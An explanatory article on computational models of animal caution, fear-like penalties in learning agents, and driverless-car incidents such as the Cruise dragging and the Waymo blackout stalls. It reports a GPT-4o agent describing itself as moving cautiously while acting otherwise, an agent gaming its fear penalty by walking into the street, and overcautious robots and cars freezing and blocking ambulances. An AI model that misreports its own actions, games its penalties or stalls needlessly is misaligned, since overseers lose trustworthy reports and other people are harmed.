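Shen and Dayan's alternative is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a decision problem by its states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the chances of moving from one state to another. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the agent doesn't know some of those chances. It updates its beliefs about them after each observation, and accounts for future updates when it plans. A visit can be worthwhile partly for what the mouse learns, because a mouse that finds the object safe can stay longer next time.

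The model mouse starts in a "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. It can visit the object cautiously or confidently. A confident visit yields more information, but the mouse is more likely to die if a predator detects it.

The mouse believes that the chance of detection rises with each step it spends at the object, as it would if a predator were gradually noticing it. If θ_j is the chance that step j adds, the hazard at step τ is

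$$h_\tau = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\tau} (1 - \theta_j)$$

A visit can last up to four steps, and the first adds no hazard (θ₁ = 0). Returning to the nest resets the hazard, so the mouse has a reason to retreat from an object that hasn't done anything and to come back later.

The belief about each θ is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with a mean of a/(a + b). Roughly, a and b are the numbers of bad and safe outcomes that the mouse behaves as if it had already seen. Each safe visit adds 1 to b. Two mice could both start with a mean of 0.30 for the second step, one with the belief Beta(0.6, 1.4) and the other with Beta(6, 14). After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate would be 0.6/12, or 0.05, and the second's would be 6/30, or 0.20. The second mouse's belief is less flexible because it starts with the equivalent of 20 outcomes instead of 2.

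Suppose both mice also put θ₃ and θ₄ at 0.30, and all ten visits lasted two steps.

| Hazard at | Before any visit | Flexible belief, ten visits | Inflexible belief, ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Step 3 | 51% | 34% | 44% |
| Step 4 | 66% | 53% | 61% |

Short visits also lower the hazard at steps the mouse has never reached, because every later hazard includes θ₂. This is why visits gradually lengthen in the model. If a mouse will stay for a third step once the hazard there falls to 35 percent, the flexible mouse needs 7 short visits and the inflexible one needs 64.

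### Why the mouse goes back

There was no food at the object, so Shen and Dayan give the modelled mouse another reason to approach: a store of exploration reward, which represents the possibility that the object is useful. The store drains while the mouse is at the object, faster on confident visits than on cautious ones. It then refills at a steady rate, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had found or allowing that the object might have changed.

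Suppose the store starts at 10, each visit halves it, each turn in the nest adds 0.5, and the mouse goes out only when the store is at least 4. The mouse then waits one turn before its second visit, three before its third and four before each later one. Many of the real mice also visited often at first and less often later.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Two mice with the same beliefs might differ in how much they mind a bad outcome. Shen and Dayan represent this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α falls, the agent gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

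A gamble pays +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Its mean is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so an agent with α = 1 accepts it. Half of the worst 10 percent of outcomes pay −10 and half pay +1, for an average of −4.5, so an agent with α = 0.1 refuses. An agent accepts only if its α is above 0.55. A possible loss much larger than the possible gain can justify caution even for an agent that uses the ordinary average, and a low α adds further caution.

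### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and Dayan sorted the 26 mice by their behavior and then searched for the settings that best reproduced each one.

| Group | Mice | Behavior | Mean hazard at step 2 | Belief about later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Began to expose their tails, then spent less time at the object | 0.22 | Low hazard, flexible |
| Intermediate | 5 | Began to expose their tails and kept up their time at the object | 0.26 | Mostly flexible, with a gradual rise up to step 3 |
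| Timid | 9 | Never exposed their tails | 0.28 | High hazard, inflexible |

The groups started with similar estimates for short visits, which is why every model mouse begins cautiously. They differed more in how dangerous they expected a long visit to be and how readily they revised their estimates. The timid mice also tended to have a lower α.

Shen and Dayan call the timid mice's predicament self-censoring. A mouse that leaves after two steps never tests the third. In the example above, its estimate for that step cannot fall below 30 percent however many short visits it makes, because θ₃ stays where it started. Its exploration store also runs down, so it makes fewer of the visits that might slowly change its mind. By the end, the object seems both less dangerous and less interesting than at first, and the danger still outweighs the interest.

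The two models predict different outcomes. In Akiti and colleagues' model, a mouse that has begun to avoid the object stops learning and stays away. In Shen and Dayan's, the store keeps refilling, so even the most timid mouse should eventually expose its tail, though this could take a very long time. The experiment was too short to settle the question, but the timid mice kept returning at a low rate, which favors Shen and Dayan's model. Making timid mice stay near the object for longer would be a useful test, because that model predicts they would switch to confident visits sooner.

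### A familiar object in a new place

Akiti and colleagues also let nine mice get used to the object in their home cages before encountering it in the arena. These mice also began with tail-behind visits, but they soon exposed their tails. So a familiar but unexpected object was enough to trigger risk assessment, while an unfamiliar object also delayed the bolder approach.

In Shen and Dayan's classification, eight of the nine were brave and one was intermediate. Compared with 11 brave mice from the main experiment, they had lower and more certain estimates of hazard, and smaller exploration stores. Three of the nine seemed to treat the object as almost certainly safe. The other six started with enough doubt to be careful at first. The new place may have raised their estimate of the hazard, or they may have forgotten some of what they had learned in the home cage. A designer would need a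 different remedy in each case, because trust depends on the place in the first and fades with time in the second.

### What the fits cannot show

Pessimistic beliefs and aversion to risk can produce the same behavior. In the gamble above, setting α to 0.5 doubles the weight on the bad outcome from 5 to 10 percent, and the result is −0.1. An agent with α at 1 gets the same result if it believes the chance of the bad outcome is 10 percent. Both agents refuse the gamble, and an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell them apart. Shen and Dayan had this problem with the mice, because they could fit the full range of behavior equally well with α fixed at 1 for every mouse, as long as the beliefs varied. Varying α with the beliefs fixed did not work, because α alone cannot make a mouse comfortable with three steps but not four.

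The fits for mice already familiar with the object suggest the same weakness. Their fitted α was higher than that of the brave mice in the main experiment, which is odd if α is a lasting trait, because time with a toy in the home cage should not change a mouse's temperament.

Each fit also used nine adjustable parameters to match only four or five summary numbers. When Shen and Dayan simulated mice with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters, they recovered the size of the exploration store and its refill rate well, but not α or most of the hazard parameters. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that the mice perform this particular calculation, and a reviewer pointed out in comments published with the paper that simpler explanations might work equally well.

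There was no real predator either, so the model mice only ever receive evidence of safety. The fits therefore don't show how a mouse would change its behavior after a narrow escape. Shen and Dayan add that a clever predator would wait until the mouse's belief had settled before attacking, much as the fraudulent supplier waits for a large order.

### When waiting is the best policy

Shen and Dayan's model explains why a mouse soon leaves an object, but a cautious animal also hesitates before it sets out. Gray and McNaughton explained that pause as time to gather information. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, showed that a pause can be the best policy even if the animal learns nothing from it.

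Food and predators often turn up together. Food that attracts prey may also alert a predator, which loses interest after waiting without a catch. If the danger is high when the food appears and then fades faster than the chance of getting the food, prey do better to wait until the worst of the danger has passed.

Suppose the food is worth 10 and the chance that it is still there after t seconds is e^(−0.1t). A predator's attack is a loss of 20, and its probability for an animal that sets out at time t is 0.5e^(−t). The expected payoff is

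$$Z(t) = 10e^{-0.1t} - 10e^{-t}$$

An animal that goes immediately has an expected payoff of zero. The expected payoff peaks at about 7.0 if the animal waits 2.6 seconds. If the attack is twice as harmful, the best wait is 3.3 seconds. But if the chance of an attack is the same at every moment, waiting only lets the food disappear, so the animal should go immediately or not at all. A delay that grows with the size of the threat therefore suggests that the animal expects the danger to fade.

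Bach tested this in four experiments with 83 people in all, using a variant of the game in which players collect tokens near a sleeping predator. The predator was equally likely to wake at any time, so hesitating gained the players nothing. They still took longer to set out when the predator was more dangerous and when they had more tokens to lose. Waiting gave them no new information, and they could have decided whether to go before each token appeared. The pattern also held when "static" that interfered with a lever replaced the predator, although people were then about 75 milliseconds faster on average.

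The hesitation in this game was optimal only given the false belief that the predator was more likely to be awake just after a token appeared. Bach (2016), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, tested for that belief directly. Twenty people watched from a safe place and tried to press a key when the predator was awake. They pressed most often just after a token appeared, even though the tokens were unrelated to when the predator was awake. This shows that they held the belief, but doesn't prove that it caused their hesitation.

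People playing for a few coins also hesitated less when waiting was dangerous. Another group started outside the safe place, where waiting exposed them to the predator, and set out about 150 milliseconds sooner than players who started inside it. But caution is again self-censoring for players who start in safety. If they wrongly expect danger right after a token appears, they have little chance to discover the mistake, because they would have to set out early to do so.

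### Caution without fear

Shen and Dayan's model mouse approaches gradually, retreats, returns and relaxes because of a belief about hazard, a store of exploration reward and a rule for weighing outcomes. Real mice may well feel afraid, but none of these calculations includes a feeling, so an engineer who wants the behavior doesn't have to simulate fear.

The engineer has to change what counts as a hazard. The worst outcome in the model is the mouse's own death, which ends all its future rewards. A robot that injured a bystander could go on collecting rewards afterward, so the same equations would give it little reason to be careful around people. Harm to others has to replace death in the model, with an explicit loss attached, and the robot's own shutdown should not count as a hazard.

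The reset also needs to change for a robot, because retreating gives a predator time to lose interest but doesn't stop a container from leaking.

An engineer can set the belief and α separately, even though nobody can yet separate them in a mouse. The choice matters because safe experience weakens a pessimistic belief but leaves a low α unchanged. For irreversible harms, it is therefore safer to build in a low α together with an accurate belief. A robot designed this way may visit new containers too briefly to learn about them. A better remedy than making the robot less cautious would be to supply the missing evidence another way, for instance by having a person inspect the container or letting the robot practice longer visits where a mistake would hurt nobody.

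## Learning agents given animal-like caution

A calculation that reproduces a mouse's caution after the fact may not make a machine cautious when it has to learn a task for itself. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) gave mice and simulated agents the same task. A standard agent succeeded about as often as the mice but never hesitated as they did. The researchers then changed how the agent learned until it paused near the entrance about as often as a mouse.

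### Mice and agents facing the same robot

Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena about 2.75 meters wide to reach water. Obstacles blocked much of the view. A robot chased any mouse it could see and fired a puff of air when it came within 27.5 centimeters. When it lost sight of the mouse, it drove to a random spot that it couldn't see.

The simulation copied the layout, the speeds and the robot's rules. The agent got a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff. It chose a move every quarter of a second, could stay where it was, and received the robot's position only when the robot was in view. It used TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning method that learns a world model and plans a few moves ahead.

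The mice succeeded in 86 percent of runs and the agent in about 80 percent. About 70 percent of the mouse runs followed the walls, while the agent always cut across the open space. The mice avoided the robot after a single puff, but the agent needed several. Agents trained with two other common methods also learned to go straight in, so the lack of hesitation isn't specific to one algorithm.

### Two changes to how the agent learns

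These agents store past experiences and retrain on batches of them. The first change made bad experiences half of every batch and amplified them by a factor of 200, in loose imitation of trauma. Oversampling alone hardly changed the agent's routes. Adding amplification made the routes more varied and made them follow the walls more, but the agent still did not wait at the entrance.

The second change concerns Q(s, a), the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Normally, the agent adjusts this estimate toward a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Han and colleagues subtracted a penalty from that value:

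$$\text{Target} = r_t + \gamma \left( Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})) - \alpha\, \mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s_{t+1}, a)] \right)$$

Here π(s_{t+1}) is the action the policy would take next, Var_a is the variance of Q across the possible actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If every move from a state is worth 0.8, the variance is zero and there is no penalty. If the robot is close, so that half the moves are worth 0.9 and half −0.9, the variance is 0.81. States where a wrong move would be very harmful therefore lose value, so the agent has a reason to put off entering them.

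| | Mice | Standard agent | Agent with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86% | About 80% | Not reported |
| Runs with waiting near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | | 20.9% | 86.1% |

"Waiting" means moving less than a tenth of the arena's width in the first six steps (1.5 seconds). The changed agent still used the center of the arena more than the mice did. Its training was unstable, and the cautious behavior appeared only with particular settings, so Han and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

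### Why a general penalty on surprise failed

Before settling on variance, the researchers tried penalizing surprise, measured by the world model's prediction error, but the agent still didn't wait. Combining this penalty with the altered memory seemed to cancel the improvement in the agent's routes.

Their explanation is that the penalty treats all surprises alike. If an agent escapes the robot by slipping around a corner but did not predict the escape, the penalty discourages that move, even though it took the agent from danger to safety. A hippocampal mismatch signal has the same limitation. The agent can also be surprised while waiting at the entrance, because the robot can come into view there.

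A sign error may be a simpler explanation. The formula printed in the paper gives the surprise term the opposite sign, which would reward unlikely states. If the team used that formula, the experiment did not test a surprise penalty.

### Was the standard agent reckless?

Han and colleagues describe the standard agent as lacking a self-preservation instinct. But with rewards of +1 and −1, going straight in may have been the right choice.

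If every failed run ended in one puff, the direct route yields an average return of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, before discounting. The agent discounts later rewards by only 0.5 percent per step, so it had little reason to hurry. Seven extra steps reduce its return by about 3.4 percent, so waiting that long is worthwhile only if it prevents enough puffs to raise the success rate from 80 to a little over 81 percent.

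Han and colleagues give no success rate for the changed agent, so it is unclear whether waiting prevented puffs. If the changed agent succeeded in 90 percent of runs, the standard agent had learned a poor strategy. If it succeeded in 80 percent or fewer, the pauses made it behave more like a mouse without improving its performance on the original measure.

Amplification may also have given the changed agent a different objective. If a factor of 200 changes the value of a puff from −1 to −200, then avoiding a 0.5 percent chance of a puff is worth as much as reaching the goal. An agent with that objective should be much more careful even if it judges danger no better than before. The mice may also have had a different objective. The researchers set the reward and penalty equal because water and air puffs are both mild, but they did not measure how much a thirsty mouse minds a puff.

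The rise in overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Overlap measures whether the agent and the mice ever visited the same places, not how often, in what order or how carefully, so an agent that wandered all over the arena would score well. The data for the changed agent also came from two separately trained agents, with α set to 0.1 and 0.2. Han and colleagues warn that combining runs can make exploration look broader than it is, since one agent may keep to the top of the arena and another to the bottom.

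The figures for waiting and run length don't have this problem and are the best evidence that the agent became more hesitant. They don't show that it used the pauses to gather information, since a pause can help even when the agent learns nothing from it, as in Bach's model. Blocking the agent's view of the arena while it waits would test this. If it still waited as often and as long, it would not be waiting to see the robot.

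### What the variance penalty measures

Variance across actions measures how much the choice of action matters, so it can be high in a place the agent knows perfectly well and low in an unfamiliar place where all its options look the same.

The agent had five networks that each estimated Q. Han and colleagues took 400 possible actions and computed a single variance over the estimates from all five networks, so the result mixes differences between actions with disagreement between networks. Disagreement between networks is a reasonable sign of unfamiliarity, since networks trained on the same experiences tend to give similar estimates for situations those experiences cover.

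The table separates the two parts, using invented values.

| Situation | Estimates of Q | Variance from actions | Variance from disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar passage, robot close | Half the moves 0.9, half −0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Familiar passage, robot far away | Half the moves 0.9, half 0.7 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar room, networks disagree | Networks rate every move 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
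| Unfamiliar room, networks share a wrong guess | All networks rate every move 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty could therefore respond to unfamiliarity in the third case, but a designer who saw only the total could not tell an unfamiliar room from a familiar, moderately dangerous one. Computing the two parts separately and checking more closely when they disagree would be more useful. Neither part would help in the last case.

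### Imitating mice and prompting a language model

Another way to make an agent cautious is to train it on recordings of cautious animals. Han and colleagues tried four methods using recordings of mice. Simply copying the mice's actions could not solve the task. Two other methods reproduced the mice's routes but not their waiting, and the fourth, implicit Q-learning, reproduced both. The team had too few recordings to learn an accurate copy of the mice's policy. Even a good copy would be reliable only in situations like those recorded, a serious limit for an agent meant to handle new ones.

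The researchers also let OpenAI's language model GPT-4o control the simulated mouse. At each step, the model received a picture of the arena and a description of the task. It dodged the robot after seeing it but entered the arena without pausing, even while describing itself as "moving cautiously towards the goal."

This trial is only suggestive. It was small because each call to the model cost money, and newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The instructions required exactly one small move at each step, with no mention of waiting. They also included a sample answer about avoiding places where the predator might be, so the model may have taken its cautious wording from the sample. Still, the gap between the model's words and its moves is a good reason to judge an agent's caution by what it does.

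### Intrinsic fear

Engineers had tried adding fear to learning agents years earlier. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) aimed to stop agents from repeating disasters they had already learned to avoid. An agent that avoids a cliff stops collecting examples of falling off it. As the old examples make up a shrinking share of its training data, the agent forgets the danger and eventually walks off the cliff again.

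Their solution was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of moves. It trains equally on states that came shortly before a catastrophe and on safe states, and it keeps the dangerous examples permanently. The agent's target for learning becomes

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available there, and λ sets the strength of the fear.

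In one test, a player earned more the higher it stood on a hill but fell off if it went too far. An ordinary agent kept falling occasionally however long it trained, while the agents with a fear model all stopped falling within 14 runs. In three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents with the fear model scored higher than those without it. In *Seaquest*, they lost lives about as often as agents without the model, so a higher score did not always mean more caution.

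Lipton and colleagues also tried oversampling catastrophes without a fear model, and it didn't help. Han and colleagues later found much the same with oversampling alone. Replaying catastrophes more often seems to do little unless the agent also learns to recognize the states that lead to them or gives them more weight.

The fear model has to look far enough ahead for the agent to avoid failure. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, some agents with a five-move warning kept failing because by then they could no longer save the pole, so the team used 20 moves instead. A robot's warning similarly has to come early enough for the robot to stop.

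Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by learning with the fear penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best ordinary policy is in dangerous states for at most a fraction ε of the time. With a perfect fear model, an agent that learns the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward per step. If ε is 1 percent, the maximum loss is 0.005 with the λ of 0.5 from the Atari games, but 0.4 with the λ of 40 from the hill. The guarantee is therefore weak when the penalty is large or the agent's work often takes it close to danger.

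The fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened and that someone has labeled. This is acceptable in a video game, but the model offers no protection against the first accident.

### Fear learned from a parent's examples

Young animals can learn to fear something from a parent without being harmed themselves. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) simulated this with an agent that had to walk along a sidewalk to a goal. Stepping into the street ended the episode without any penalty, so the agent got no direct signal that the street was bad.

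The researchers gave the agent 38 short image sequences that showed an approach to the street and 38 that did not. A memory network compared the agent's last three views with these examples, and the agent received a penalty when the match to the dangerous ones exceeded a threshold. When the threshold was low, the agent received a penalty even if its views only loosely resembled the dangerous examples.

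Episodes lasted at most 150 steps. The agent survived for an average of 115 steps without fear, and for 129, 135 and 108 steps with thresholds of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95. The first two thresholds kept it out of the street for longer, but it almost never reached the goal. Its average task reward was 0.001 or less in every fear condition, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a policy already known to work.

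An earlier design that compared single images did worse. It gave the agent a penalty at every step, averaging about half a point. Surviving to the end would have brought a total penalty of about 73, while the goal was worth at most 1, so the agent scored higher by walking into the street. The agent survived for only 61 steps on average. A designer who adds a penalty for danger has to check that the agent can't avoid the penalty by causing the outcome it was meant to prevent.

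### A driving controller with a fear signal

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, describe a controller for a simulated car at intersections without traffic lights. Several world models predict what will happen over the next few steps, and the controller combines their predictions into a fear signal:

$$\text{Fear} = \beta\, \bar{p} + (1 - \beta)\, \bar{\sigma}$$

Here p̄ is the average predicted risk of collision, σ̄ is the average spread the models predict for the car's future state, and β weights the two. In a simple form of graded defense, the car follows a policy that balances progress against risk when fear is low and switches to a second policy when fear is high. The second policy limits the car's actions according to how hard it needs to brake to avoid nearby vehicles.

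The spread term measures something closer to expected uncertainty than to unfamiliarity. Each model learns how variable the outcome usually is, so a busy intersection can have a large spread even if the car has crossed it many times. Disagreement between the models would be a better sign of an unfamiliar situation, but averaging their predicted spreads discards that information.

The spread term also made little difference. Over three rounds of 150 episodes, adding it to collision risk raised the number of successes from 443 to 444 in the simplest scene and from 435 to 439 in a busier one. At the hardest single intersection, the full controller succeeded in 97.1 percent of episodes, only two more out of 450 than its best competitor. On a route with six intersections, it succeeded in 94.0 percent, against 92.2 percent for an earlier controller whose fear depended only on the current state.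 These scores come from the training episodes, so they don't show how the controller would handle traffic it had not trained on.

Even with the fear signal, the car drove in a way that Rong and colleagues call "somewhat aggressive." Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to crash at their current speeds. In the busier of those two scenes, the car's median was 1.0 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the controller with the widest margin. The car crossed faster than its competitors and crashed slightly less often, but it left less room for prediction errors.

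### When caution becomes avoidance

Caution can also last too long. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) shows how this can happen in a simple planner that searches a ten-by-ten grid for food. The agent can see where the food is but not which food is poisonous. After eating poisonous food, it assigns a penalty to the places it associates with the experience and adds that penalty to the length of any route through them.

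In one example, the agent took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away. In another, it went to food five moves away when other food was only four away. Howard calls this phobic avoidance. The detours are small, and two examples aren't enough to tell how long such avoidance lasts, but it could easily persist for the same reason the timid mice's caution around the toy block did.

Suppose a bad experience adds a penalty of 3 moves to a short route, and the detour is two moves longer. If the remembered penalty fades by 5 percent a day, the agent returns to the short route after 8 days. If the designer amplifies the experience by a factor of 200, as Han and colleagues did during training, the agent stays away for 112 days. If the memory never fades, the agent keeps taking the detour in both cases.

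A penalty for uncertainty can have the same effect before anything bad has happened. Howard describes an agent that keeps moving around the mapped part of its surroundings even though its goal lies outside it. He suggests giving the agent a bonus for new information, lowering the penalty as nearby areas prove safe, and making the agent cross the boundary after a set time unless the estimated risk is too high. He doesn't test these remedies. Forcing the agent to cross after a set time would be a poor choice where harm is irreversible, because waiting provides no evidence that the area outside is safe.

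### Caution about new things or about known dangers

The mice in Han and colleagues' experiment had repeated sessions in the arena, so much of their hesitation was probably a response to a robot they already knew. The artificial agents' caution also depends mostly on dangers that their designers had specified or that they had already learned from experience. The table lists each agent's probable response to a harmless toy block, based on the agent's design.

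| Agent | What raises its caution | Likely response to a new toy block |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' changed agent | Large differences between estimates of Q | None, since its inputs describe only its own position, the robot, the goal and puffs |
| Lipton and colleagues' agent | States like those before past catastrophes | Unpredictable, since the fear model has no relevant examples |
| Sanchez and colleagues' agent | Views like the parent's dangerous examples | Caution only if the block happens to resemble them |
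| Rong and colleagues' controller | Predicted collisions and variable outcomes | None, unless its sensors report the block as a vehicle |
| Howard's planner | Places linked to bad meals | None |

Simulations, like fitted models, can show that a rule is enough to produce a behavior, but not that mice use that rule. Removing one part of a simulated agent at a time can also show which part produces the behavior. Simulations reveal failures without hurting anyone, as with the agent that walked into the street, but they can't show that an agent will be careful around a hazard its designers left out of the simulation.

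A direct test of novelty would use an agent whose sensors can register the block and whose training included nothing like it. Researchers would compare how the agent approaches the block and a familiar object, then repeat the safe contact with the block to see whether its caution fades. An agent that stops learning after training would fail the second part because its caution could not change with experience.

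## Driverless cars: when stopping is not the safe choice

A driverless taxi that pauses in traffic may block an ambulance, a risk that doesn't arise when a simulated agent pauses at the entrance to an arena.

Stopping to watch is a safe first response for an animal if stopping endangers few others, the animal can learn more about the danger by watching, and the danger comes from outside, so that keeping still or backing away reduces the risk. Any of these conditions can fail for a machine. Engineers first ran into this problem with robots that had to move through crowds.

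### The freezing robot problem

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). A cautious robot predicts where each pedestrian might go and avoids all those places. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks, so the areas it has to avoid keep growing. In a dense crowd, these areas eventually cover every route, and the robot stops.

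Suppose three people, each half a meter wide, walk side by side toward a robot in a corridor 6 meters wide, with 1.5 meters between each person and the next. The robot needs a gap of 0.8 meters to pass. If its uncertainty about each person's position grows by 0.3 meters per second on either side, the gap it can assume is clear shrinks to 0.9 meters after one second and 0.3 meters after two. If the people are two seconds away, the robot finds no safe path.

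According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly could freeze if it had no model of how people and robots cooperate. Five people spread across the same corridor would leave gaps of half a meter, too narrow for the robot. They would probably make room as it approached, but a forecast made without such a model would not include that.

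*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that predicts the zone where it would freeze or obstruct people, then steers around it. In difficult indoor tests, this reduced freezing by more than 80 percent compared with earlier methods.

### The Cruise car that moved too soon

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of the intersection. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car.

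Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, apart from brief detections |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane; braking now would avoid her entirely |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
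| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet |

The Cruise car detected an object in its way, braked and registered a collision, but then misinterpreted what had happened. An engineering consultancy found that it failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The dragging therefore did not result from a simple failure to notice something new, even though the scenario was unusual and Cruise staff called it unrealistic.

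The car treated the collision as a side impact, so it tried to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Here that meant pulling out of traffic. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them.

The car finally stopped because of a much cruder signal, a loss of traction. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel spin, and the car responded by slowing to a stop. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The car could stop without identifying why it was moving abnormally, which is a good argument for letting a simple mismatch signal interrupt an action even when a more detailed model detects no problem.

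The woman suffered severe injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, the DMV said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24 percent. It also recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

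Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision, even if it blocks traffic. In this case, staff connected about three seconds after the first stop, although their video was slightly delayed. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged a design that moved off quickly.

The case therefore supports halting and watching, though the retreat failed. A mouse that backs away from a toy block reduces its danger, but the Cruise car was itself the danger to the woman underneath, so pulling over did not get her away from it.

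### The Waymo cars that waited for an answer

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had cars throughout the area. Its engineers had prepared the cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

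Sometimes a car asks a remote worker for confirmation before it crosses an intersection. The worker gives advice but does not take control, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. The car waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution.

The unfamiliar part was how many cars needed confirmation at once. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

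A sensible check can cause a traffic jam. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remote team can answer 10 requests a minute and the outage produces 12. After 10 minutes, 20 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to get an answer. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes.

Suppose that crossing an intersection without confirmation carries an expected loss of 1 unit from possible crashes, that confirmation removes this risk, and that a waiting car causes a loss of 0.5 units a minute by blocking others. Waiting is the better choice if the answer comes within two minutes. If the wait has grown to six minutes half an hour later, waiting causes a loss of 3 units to avoid a loss of 1. The intersection is no more dangerous than before, but stopping does more harm because so many other cars are also waiting for confirmation that each answer takes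 longer.

Much of the disruption affected other people. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

SFCTA also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have mistaken stops for cars. Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, so the total does not measure how often the cars hesitated at dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

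Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there need less confirmation. Marking an area gives each car information it could not get by watching its own intersection. It also deliberately reduces the cars' caution, and it depends on someone marking the right area.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the jams show why the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. If merely pausing in an active lane counts, a car can meet the definition while creating a new hazard.

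### The Waymo cars that entered closed lanes

In early November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past two highway patrol cars that were weaving between lanes to slow traffic (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*).

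Waymo says a car may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances and keep driving in it (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). That explanation does not establish whether the cars on Route 101 missed the closure or detected it and responded badly.

Construction zones were already a known hazard for Waymo. In April, six of its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and in May seven had driven between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. A better novelty detector would not have helped in May if the problem was the software's priorities.

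Waymo updated the software in June to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The November incidents happened despite the update, and they do not show which part of it fell short.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but the cars had put construction workers at risk. The DMV barred them from the state's freeways starting November 11 and called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

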